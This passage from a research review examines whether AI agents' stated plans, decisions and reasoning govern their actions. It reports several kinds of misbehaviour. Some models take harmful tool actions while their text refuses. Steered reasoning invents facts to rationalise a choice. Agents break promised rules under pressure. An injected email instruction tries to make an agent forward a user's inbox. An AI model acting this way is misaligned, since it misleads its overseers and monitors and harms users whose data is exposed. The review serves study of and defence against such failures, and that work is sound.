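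Yet hierarchical plans had the highest success rate on SWE-bench for all three models. DeepSeek's averaged 13.7 steps, of which it completed two. Carrying out the whole plan cannot be what made them useful. The division of work among several workers may have helped, as may the extra computation, since hierarchical and search plans generally used more model calls and more tokens. (Security systems that enforce plans have a different aim, which is to stop harmful actions.)

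### Good plans and successful runs

A person who approves a plan usually judges it by how sensible it looks. Oota and colleagues tested a version of this judgment by having Gemma-4 score DeepSeek's and Qwen's ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. They gave Gemma-4 the goal, the available tools and the plan, but no record of what happened next.

DeepSeek's advisory and sequential plans tied for the highest score of any plan type, at 2.84, but only 48% of the runs with advisory plans succeeded. Its search plans scored 2.53, and about 91% of the runs with them succeeded. Within each type, the correlation between a plan's score and the run's success was never stronger than 0.181, so the score accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success.

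Most of the scores were close to the maximum, which makes a strong correlation hard to find, and a better judge might have noticed flaws that this one missed. The result is still evidence against approving a plan just because it looks good, at least in environments where success depends on facts that the planner does not yet have.

### Declaring only the next action

An agent can also declare just its next move. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Each model wrote out its reasoning, stated its decision on a line beginning with the tag "DECISION", and then gave its action as JSON.

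The tagged decision differed from the action in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Flash-Lite. DeepSeek-Reasoner's figure is less certain because only 62% of its responses included the tag.

Wang then ignored the tags and used a simple program that took the last phrase such as "should raise" in the reasoning text as the decision. By this measure, the decision and the action differed in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of that apparent inconsistency arose because the program misidentified the decision. When a player mentioned two moves, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger," the program often picked the wrong one. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

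A plan field can make a model's declared plan much easier to check, even if it does not change what the model does. An auditor who relies on free text could report a serious problem where there is almost none.

### From stated reasons to the stated decision

The larger mismatch came earlier, between the reasons and the decision. To find it, Wang required the model to write four labelled lines before acting. The first gave its equity, which is its estimated chance of winning the hand. The second gave the pot odds, which are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call. For example, calling 10 chips into a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or about 0.167. The third line restated this rule from the prompt:

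- fold if equity is below the pot odds;
- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds;
- otherwise call.

The fourth line gave the decision. In one case, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.217, so the rule required a raise. Haiku decided to call, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents." It then called, so comparing the decision with the action would have found nothing wrong.

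Haiku misapplied the rule in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3%), and in all but one of them it made the more cautious choice. Poor arithmetic would probably have produced mistakes in both directions. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in 3.1% of its decisions, mostly because of poor equity estimates and close calls.

Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, add no qualitative caveats, and follow the numbers even when that meant raising with a weak-looking hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions in a direct comparison at the same table. Agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%.

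The higher agreement does not show that Haiku played better poker, because the reference action came from nearly the same rule, which Wang describes as a simplified heuristic. A good player might call with a 42% chance against several opponents. Wang calls the rule the agent's own, but it came from the prompt, so Haiku may have been overriding a crude instruction. The output is still misleading, because a reader who saw only the numbers and the rule would predict the wrong move.

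### Declarations made in a separate run

The poker-playing models could read their declared decisions when they wrote their actions. In other studies, the model made its declaration in one run and acted in another. Separate runs test whether a model can predict its own behaviour, not whether it follows a plan it can see.

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. In one run the model could not act and had to name the tools the task required, and in the other it worked on the task freely.

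Some tasks, such as translation, needed no tools. On these, GPT-5.5 correctly said that it needed none but then used at least one in 45% of cases, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking in 42%. Thinking helped when the task did require tools. Qwen3-235B named the right tools but then failed to use the right set in 44% of cases without thinking and 4% with it. Departing from the forecast did not always lead to failure, since GPT-5.5 still passed 87% of the tasks that needed no tools.

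General statements of values are even further from a specific action. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of ten values, such as security and tradition, they would encourage when advising a person with a dilemma. The models then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning. A judge model labelled the values in the advice, and the researchers scored how well those values matched the stated ones.

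| Model | Match without written reasoning | Match with written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Random labels would score about 0.3 and a perfect match 1. Written reasoning slightly weakened the match for three of the four models. However, some of the mismatch comes from values that the advice doesn't mention, and good advice need not mention every value the adviser holds. Correcting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning. For GPT-4o, two rounds of edits to the advice raised the match from 0.451 to 0.577, while two rounds of edits to the reasoning raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444.

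Promises also can't help predict which runs will break the rules if every agent makes the same promise. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every agent promised strong compliance with its rules before the test, but the agents broke those rules under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model.

### Why the next action is easier to forecast than a whole plan

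Wang's results and those of Oota and colleagues cover different spans of time, so they may not conflict even though they look contradictory. The poker decision and the action appear a few words apart in the same response, and the model receives no new information between them. An agent in a household or on a website receives a new result after every action, so by the sixth step of a plan it has information that it lacked when it wrote the plan.

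A small chance of deviating at each step cannot explain the difference. If an agent matched each declared step 99% of the time, as the poker players roughly did, it would follow a ten-step plan in full 90% of the time. Outside WebArena, agents fully followed at most 21% of their plans of eight to ten steps. Either the results of earlier actions changed the later ones, or the scoring missed steps that agents completed.

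Even among plans with three steps or fewer, agents on SWE-bench followed only 33–48%. A step such as finding the cause of a bug is vague and depends heavily on what the code contains, while "call" in poker specifies exactly one legal move. Neither study varied only the delay between declaration and action, so the relative importance of delay, new information and vague wording is unknown.

An experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a declaration made just before acting is accurate. The researchers interrupted the model gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning as it moved through a small grid, and forced it to choose a direction each time. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. At the last interruption, the forced choice matched the final move in all 1,276 decisions.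 So by the time the model states a decision at the end of its reasoning, the choice has usually been stable for some time. The experiment tested only one model in one simple environment.

Some models do contradict themselves within a single turn. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model responded to a harmful request with a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model took the harmful action while its text refused or objected. A monitor that read only the text would have recorded these cases as safe refusals. The rate was 50% for Llama 4 Scout and 38% for Llama 3.1 8B, but 1% for GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls in response to harmful requests, so they have no rate. Wang's low rates therefore may not carry over to weaker models or to requests that safety training teaches models to refuse.

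### When an agent should depart from its plan

The coding agent should drop its plan to fix `parse_date` if the file shows that the function works, but nothing in the file would justify disabling the failing test instead. Oota and colleagues would score both departures as broken plans. To tell adaptation from unjustified deviation, an auditor has to look at the results the agent saw just before it departed from the plan.

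Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, offers a theory of when a change is worthwhile. A failed step can also undermine the later steps that depend on it. For a plan of *n* steps, the average number of steps to recheck after one random failure is

1 + *R*/*n*,

where *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends on another, directly or indirectly. The three-step coding plan has three such pairs, so a failure affects two steps on average. In a ten-step plan where each step depends on the one before, it affects 5.5. Long chains therefore break down easily even when the agent behaves sensibly, which may account for some of the decline that Oota and colleagues found.

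Let *d* be the share of the plan that a failure affects. The agent can repair the plan, write a new one or give up, and the values of these options are:

- repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c<sub>R</sub>*(*d*) − σ*n*δ<sub>R</sub>(*d*)
- new plan: *V* − *c<sub>P</sub>* − σ*n*δ<sub>P</sub>
- give up: *W*

Here *V* is the value of completing the best plan still available, Δ is the loss in quality from patching the old plan, and *c<sub>R</sub>* and *c<sub>P</sub>* are the costs of repairing and replanning. The two δ terms measure how much of the plan each option changes, and σ is the cost each changed step imposes on others, such as a reviewer who has already approved the plan. *W* is the value of the fallback, such as handing the task to a person.

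Suppose an agent has a ten-step plan. Replanning would carry a penalty of 5 units and change 60% of the steps. Repairing the plan would carry a penalty of 20*d*, which combines effort and lost quality, and change a share 0.4*d* of the steps. If nobody else relies on the plan, σ is 0 and the agent should replan once *d* exceeds 5/20, or 25%. If each changed step adds a penalty of 1 unit for others, the two options are equal when 20*d* + 4*d* = 5 + 6, so the threshold rises to about 46%. These numbers are illustrative, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones. Tewari checked the mathematics numerically but did not test the policy on language-model agents.

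The theory also implies that as models make planning nearly effortless, the main reason to keep a worse plan is that other people or systems depend on it. An agent working alone can replace its plan whenever a better one appears. But if a person has approved the plan and the agent replaces it without telling them, that person is relying on a forecast the agent has already discarded. A sequential plan leaves a record of each revision, but the approval still applies to the original version unless the agent asks again.

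## Edited plans and evidence from inside the model

In the poker study, the models' actions closely matched their stated decisions, but the models might have made the same moves after stating different ones. An editing test can settle whether the statements caused the actions by changing the plan, keeping the task fixed and checking whether the decision changes too.

### Editing checklists, queries and traces

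Somov and colleagues ran this test on twelve open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into the answer, so each edit to the structure implies exactly one new answer.

- In RiceChem, the model grades 1,233 student answers in chemistry. It marks each item of a rubric true or false, and the grade is the number of true items.
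- In AVeriTeC, it fact-checks 178 claims. It answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about each claim, and those answers determine whether the verdict is "supported" or "refuted".
- In TabFact, it checks 1,252 statements against tables. It writes a query, and the result of running the query is the answer.
- In CRUXEval, it predicts the output of 788 short Python functions. It writes a trace of the variables' values line by line, and the trace determines the output.

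Each model first wrote the structure and an answer. If the structure was correct, the researchers introduced an error that changed the answer the structure implied. If the structure was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one. They then put the edited structure into the model's response, with the task still visible, and the model wrote only the final answer.

One chemistry question asked why each further electron takes more energy to remove from silicon. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric items true for one student and gave a grade of 7. One of those seven items was whether the student had correctly related potential energy to ionization energy. When the researchers changed it to false, the rule implied a grade of 6, and the model answered 6.

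For another student, the same model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. The paper treats this rubric as implying 6, which does not match the paper's own rule. When the researchers inserted the correct rubric, with two true items, the model followed the correction and answered 2, even though its first grade had not followed from its own rubric.

*C* is again the rule that turns a structure into an answer. In case *i*, the model writes the structure *m<sub>i</sub>* and the answer *y<sub>i</sub>*. After the researchers replace the structure with *m<sub>i</sub>*\*, it answers *y<sub>i</sub>*\*. The study uses two main scores:

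- The score before the edit is the share of cases in which *y<sub>i</sub>* = *C*(*m<sub>i</sub>*).
- The strong score is the share in which *y<sub>i</sub>* = *C*(*m<sub>i</sub>*) and also *y<sub>i</sub>*\* = *C*(*m<sub>i</sub>*\*).

The student whose grade changed from 7 to 6 counts toward both scores. If the model had repeated the 7 after the edit, the case would have counted only toward the pre-edit score. The gap between the scores is therefore the share of cases in which the model followed its own structure but not the edited one.

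| Task | Average before edit | Average strong score | Gap in points | Qwen3-235B before edit | Qwen3-235B strong score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.46 | 18 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.46 | 24 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.22 | 7 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.23 | 24 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18–23 points on three of the tasks. That range appears to leave out the largest model, which raises the upper end to 24. The small gap on TabFact offers limited reassurance, because the models' answers rarely matched their own queries even before the edits. Where they did match, the models failed to follow the edit in about 25% of cases, close to the 28% on RiceChem.

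The largest drop was on code traces, where Qwen3-235B's answer agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases but with both the original and the edited trace in only 16%. An audit that checked only for agreement with the original trace would have ranked this model's traces as the most reliable of the twelve.

### Prompts, tools and preference training

A model may ignore an edit because it treats the edited structure as a mistake. The standard prompt had no warning that the structure might be edited, so Somov and colleagues tried two stronger prompts. In the milder one, they explained that the structure might have been altered and should take priority over the original task. In the other, they called the structure the "ultimate truth" and told the model that only compliance with it would count.

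The effects were inconsistent. With the strongest prompt, Qwen-3 8B's strong score rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. Llama-3.1 8B's strong score fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on RiceChem but rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on AVeriTeC.

The results for some larger models are better than the paper's summary suggests. On AVeriTeC, the strongest prompt raised Qwen-3 32B's strong score from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B's from 0.59 to 0.75. Qwen3-235B's strong score fell to 0.01, but its accuracy also fell to zero. Guessing between two verdicts would do far better, so the scoring program probably could not parse the model's answers.

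Another remedy was to hand the last step to a tool. In the rubric task, the model passed its list of true and false values to a small program, which computed the grade. The gap then fell below 3 points in most combinations of the eight models and four tasks. The exceptions included Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points) on RiceChem, because small models had trouble copying the rubric into a valid tool call.

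Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, such as adding up the items. But the tool also prevents the model from answering directly from the task, so it could have succeeded by fixing either problem. For code traces, the researchers favour the second explanation, that capable models bypassed the trace and computed the output from the function.

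The tool forces the answer to follow from the structure, much as a harness enforces a plan, so every error in the structure carries over into the answer. With the tool, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval and from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC, and hardly changed on RiceChem. Without the tool, a model could write a faulty query and still answer correctly. Malformed tool calls may also have caused some of the drop.

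The researchers also trained two models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred kind more likely. In each pair, the preferred response followed an edited structure and the other kept the original answer. Qwen-3 8B's strong score rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CRUXEval.

On AVeriTeC, the same training raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its score before the edit from 0.72 to 0.93, but its strong score fell from 0.31 to 0.29. After training, the verdicts almost always agreed with the checklists, yet editing a checklist still usually didn't change the verdict. Training that improves agreement can therefore make a plan look more trustworthy without increasing its effect on the answer.

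### When ignoring the edit gives the right answer

A model that ignores a false edit may just be giving the correct answer. In one of the code examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace has *y* = 4 and the output is 8. The researchers changed the trace to *y* = 7, which implies an output of 14. But the model can still see the function, so if it answers 8, it fails the test even though its answer is correct.

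This probably explains much of the result on code, where the models that could best work out the answer themselves depended least on the trace. Across the six Qwen models, accuracy rose from 26% for the smallest to 71% for the largest, while the gap grew unevenly from 13 to 58 points.

Accuracy cannot explain why models failed to follow corrections, though, because a corrected structure leads to the right answer. Most models followed false edits more often than corrections, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the researchers made corrections only where a model had first gone wrong, and those cases were probably harder. Even so, models that were only protecting correct answers should have followed corrections more often than false edits.

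The objection is also weaker for plans of action than for traces. A trace contains facts that the program can contradict, whereas a plan consists largely of choices. Suppose a reviewer changes "Edit line 22 of test.py" to "Correct parse_date in dates.py". Nothing in the task makes the new step false, so accuracy would not justify an agent's editing the test anyway. None of the four tasks includes an edit of this kind. Agents might follow such edits more readily because nothing contradicts them, but a separate experiment would be needed to test this.

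### Editing one step of free-form reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applied a similar test to free-form reasoning by an agent built on GPT-4o. The method reverses the logic of the first reasoning step and lets the agent continue from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rates the similarity, *S*, between the new answer and the original on a scale from 0 to 1. The sensitivity to the edit is 1 − *S*.

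The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematics cases. In one example, the first step was changed to a denial that humans cause global warming, and the agent still reached nearly the same answer. Khanzadeh concludes that the model's stored knowledge determines such answers and that the written reasoning has little effect on them.

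The experiment does not establish that much. The agent wrote new reasoning after the edited step, so it could correct the error in writing, and Khanzadeh reports that it often did. The final answer may then have depended on the corrected text. Somov and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model write only the answer after the edit. A user would also want the agent to reject a false statement about the climate.

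The sample size is also unclear. The paper describes 500 questions but elsewhere refers to an audit of 30 reasoning traces. The figures for separate subjects, 92% and 96%, cannot come from those 30, because they would require at least 35 traces in total. The contrast between mathematics and factual questions is still plausible, because a model can recall a fact but usually has to calculate a sum.

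### Robot models that reason before moving

A car's planned path offers a more concrete check on a model's stated reasons than a second written answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving models that turn camera images into a path. Before producing the path, the paper's model describes the scene, justifies a move and names a manoeuvre, such as keeping to the lane. The paper distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the path.

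In 200 scenes, researchers compared versions of a driving model called Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. The predicted path often improved even when the written reasoning had not changed or had become less accurate about the scene.

Foutter and colleagues then used Google's Gemini to check five links, including whether the justification fitted the scene and whether the path carried out the manoeuvre. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the starting model passed all five checks 27.7% of the time. Training that rewarded only an accurate path raised this to 43.4%. Adding a reward for consistent reasoning raised it to 61.4%, though the path error was about 4% larger than with accuracy-only training.

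The researchers prove that, with a perfect judge, a model whose path comes entirely from its reasoning must pass every check. But as with self-consistency, passing does not prove that the reasoning is faithful.

To get closer to a causal test, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. One model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist, then planned to speed up. The model trained for consistency responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes versus three, too small a difference to support a claim about training.

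The edit also changed the scene rather than the reasoning. A new hazard can influence the path directly, so a correct response does not show that the reasoning produced it. The appropriate test would be to overwrite "keep to the lane" with "turn right" and check whether the car turns. Foutter and colleagues describe this test but consider it generally impractical as a training objective.

### Edits to the text and edits inside the model

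Okcu and colleagues edited the reasoning directly in their grid-world experiment with gpt-oss-20b. They combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. They did this for 396 pairs and had the model choose a move for each.

Although the prompt contained the current grid, the model gave an average probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move from the transplanted reasoning and only 0.13–0.17 to the move that had originally followed the prompt. The result was similar whether the researchers transplanted the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning.

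The researchers could also change the model's preferred move by adding a single sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. This worked every time when the model had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases overall.

The researchers compared these effects with edits to the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model toward a chosen behaviour. Steering toward a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. The researchers also replaced all the activations for up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning with the donor's. At the layer where this worked best, the model made the donor's move in 20.8% of cases.

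The activations may have mattered even though these edits had a weak effect. The researchers changed only a short stretch near the end, so the model could still use its activations for all the earlier reasoning. Okcu and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to the edits they tested.

The reasoning text influenced gpt-oss-20b much more than the traces influenced Qwen3-235B. One likely reason is that Somov and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' thinking and used tasks that the models could often solve directly, whereas gpt-oss-20b normally uses reasoning to work out its move. The edits also differed, since the sentence added to gpt-oss-20b's reasoning named the move outright. Together, the results suggest that a written plan has the most influence when the model needs it to work out what to do.

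### Decisions that exist before the reasoning

A model may already lean toward an action before it starts writing its plan. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. They usually evaluate the probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

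Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Just before the reasoning began, the best probe's AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 in the other. Its predictions matched those of a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

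The researchers then steered the models toward or away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions when thinking was on, while steering in an unrelated direction changed none.

In one case, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music. When the researchers steered it toward a tool call, it noted the mismatch in its reasoning, concluded that the user must have wanted to set the volume, and called the tool to set it to 100.

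Two judge models compared the reasoning before and after steering. On one benchmark, they agreed on how to describe 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the new reasoning relied on invented facts, values or intentions. In the other 5, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak excuse. Such reasoning would mislead a monitor that reads only the text.

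The experiment shows that reasoning can rationalize a decision, but it doesn't show that the original decision was final before the reasoning began. The researchers derived the push from activations recorded before the reasoning but kept applying it while the model reasoned and acted, so it could have changed the reasoning or the final choice directly.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that whether a model settles on an answer early depends on the task. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of questions with two possible answers. Before the models began reasoning, probes predicted their answers about anachronisms and social behaviour almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98, but scored only 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction.

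Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. It made almost no difference on anachronisms. This fits the idea that models work out difficult answers as they write, but already have the easy answers and write reasoning to justify them.

An early answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half its answers about anachronisms. The models did not need the reasoning on that task, but it could still change their answers.

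Steering produced some of the same excuses that Esakkiraja and colleagues found. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In other cases, the premises were true but the answer did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues also tested a model trained specifically to reason, and had some success predicting its answers but little success steering them.

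In the grid world, too, the model settled on a move before stating its decision. Okcu and colleagues could identify an explicit statement of the decision in 753 cases. In all but one, the model's preferred move had stopped changing before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. But the preferred move had changed six times on average before settling, so the model did not simply start with a choice and defend it.

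### What a successful probe proves

If a probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information that predicts the outcome, though that information is not necessarily a decision. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) trained probes on the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B just before each step of an agent's work. The probes predicted with 75.3% and 71.4% accuracy, respectively, whether the step required a tool.

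The correct answers for these probes came from the dataset, not from what the models did. In about 75% of the cases where GPT-OSS 20B failed to make a required call, the probe still indicated that the model needed a tool. A probe that tracked the model's decision would have predicted no call. This probe seems to have detected the need for a tool, which is useful for catching omitted calls but does not show what the model is about to do.

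Tatsat and Shater also removed the internal features the probe relied on most, many of them related to numbers or formal language. Removing ten features changed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction in 4 of 10 cases. Because they removed the features only from the probe's input, the test shows what the probe uses but not what causes the model to call a tool.

A probe may even be detecting the content of the request rather than the model's plan. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, predicted which tool a request required by comparing the model's activations with averages from example requests. A separate program given only the request predicted the tool about as well. A request such as "What's the weather?" indicates that a weather tool is needed, whether or not the model has chosen one.

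To separate the choice from the request, the researchers shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer even though the request stayed the same. For Gemma 3 4B, the activations pointed to the answer given with the current order 172 times and to the answer given with the other order 75 times, which suggests that the activations contained some information about the choice itself. For Qwen 3 4B, the activations pointed to each answer 76 times. Llama 3.1 8B failed the test the researchers had set in advance.

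Their steering results are stronger evidence that activations influence the choice. Across eight models, steering produced the full name of the target tool for 56–78% of the tool pairs from a list of 15, while random pushes did so for at most 3 of 210. At the last layer, steering did little more than raise the score of the first token in the tool's name. In the middle layers, it worked better than a push that only raised that score, so part of the choice was already present there.

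A direction in a model's activations may predict an outcome well and still be a poor one to steer along. *ChainSearch* (2026) makes this point about a model trained on a search task, where a probe gets better during the reasoning at predicting whether the final answer will be correct. The steering that failed in the grid world is another example, since a readout from the same activations predicted how settled the model's choice was. To find out whether a particular plan matters, a developer therefore still has to change that plan and watch what the agent does.

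## Systems that refuse actions outside the plan

Oota and colleagues enforced plans to help agents finish tasks, but security researchers do so to prevent harm, mainly from prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. The user's request and the attacker's instructions both reach the model as text, and models do not reliably tell them apart.

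*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic defence "plan-then-execute". The agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) adds that the plan must not change while the agent carries it out.

### An email task, step by step

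Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize Alice's latest email and send the summary to john@company.com. The email quotes a stranger's message, which contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. An ordinary ReAct agent reads that instruction in the same context as the user's request and may obey it. With a binding plan, the task goes as follows.

1. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but no emails. It writes this plan:

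```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="Alice")
summary = summarize(email)
send_email(to="john@company.com", body=summary)
```

2. The harness stores the plan, and nothing the agent reads later can add a step.
3. The harness runs the first step and saves the result as `email`.
4. The model reads the email to summarize it. It comes across the hidden line and proposes forwarding the inbox.
5. The harness compares this proposal with the plan, finds no such step, and refuses it or asks the user.
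6. The model writes the summary, and the harness sends it to the address in the plan.

The plan fixes which actions run and in what order, but not what they contain. The hidden line could still distort the summary, and John would then receive false information from a colleague he trusts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out the same weakness in an assistant that emails the day's calendar to the user's boss.

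Some plans must leave details to be filled in during execution. A request to tell "my regular collaborators" about a vacation requires a search for the recipients, so untrusted data may influence who receives the message. A plan that lists only the allowed tools offers even less protection. For example, an assistant limited to finding and moving files could move a private document to a public drive while still following its plan.

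### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a stricter system, CaMeL, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that it divides the work between two models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program without seeing any untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. In the email task, the model that reads the hidden line therefore cannot forward anything. The program can contain branches, such as one for emails with attachments and one for emails without. Untrusted data can affect which branch runs but cannot create a new one.

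CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending a summary of private files to anyone who lacks permission to read them. This limits where harmful content can go, but it cannot ensure that the summary is true.

*Trident* (2026) compared CaMeL with an unrestricted agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as paying bills and handling email. The researchers ran each task normally and then made 909 runs with hidden instructions.

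| Model | Design | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Unrestricted | 82.5% | 56.9% | 34.1% | $0.012 |
| GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0.0% | $0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unrestricted | 86.6% | 86.8% | 0.0% | $0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CaMeL | 46.4% | 50.8% | 0.0% | $0.076 |

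CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack it completed only about half as many tasks as the unrestricted agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack unaided, so the restrictions added no measurable security on this benchmark. The Trident evaluation excluded the newest models because their training teaches them to resist these standard attacks. The results therefore show what enforcement adds to a vulnerable model, but are weaker evidence of its value for a current one.

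*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a more favourable account of CaMeL, describing its task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Differences in models and set-up may explain the disagreement. In the Trident experiments, for example, a single refused call ended the whole run.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the fixed plan on its own by running CaMeL without data policies on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it, and 0.0% with their extension, multi-CaMeL, which passes trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. The extension reduced the number of tasks completed, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest of the five tested.

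### Rules on the order of actions

A developer can restrict what an agent does without fixing the whole plan. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) distinguishes a plan, which describes how the agent may complete the task, from a policy, which specifies what it is allowed to do. Agent-C, a system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025), enforces policies about the order of tool calls and leaves other decisions to the agent.

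One of its rules requires a shop's agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. Formally, every call to `get_order_details` at a time *t* must follow a call to `find_user_id_by_email` at some time *t*′ < *t*. The full rule also requires that the email search found a customer and that the order belongs to that customer.

Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls, and a logic solver checks whether any continuation of that record could satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C blocks the call. For example, if a rule says that an agent must close every file it opens, an agent with an open file has not yet broken the rule, because it can still close the file.

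With open-weight models, Agent-C uses constrained decoding to enforce the order of tool calls as well as their format. It checks each call during generation, discards it if it breaks a rule, and lets the model try again from that point. Companies that offer closed models do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the start. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks when calls were checked during generation and 36.5% when the model was prompted again.

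Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench.

| Model and setting | Unrestricted runs that followed all rules | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
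| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, every run followed the rules, as the design guarantees. The gains in completed tasks are harder to interpret because a task counted as complete only if the agent also followed every rule. Unrestricted Qwen3-32B followed every rule in only 37.7% of the retail tasks, so it could not have scored higher than that even if it had given every customer the right result. Still, the model scored 53.3% with Agent-C, which means it often found a permitted way to finish the task after a refusal.

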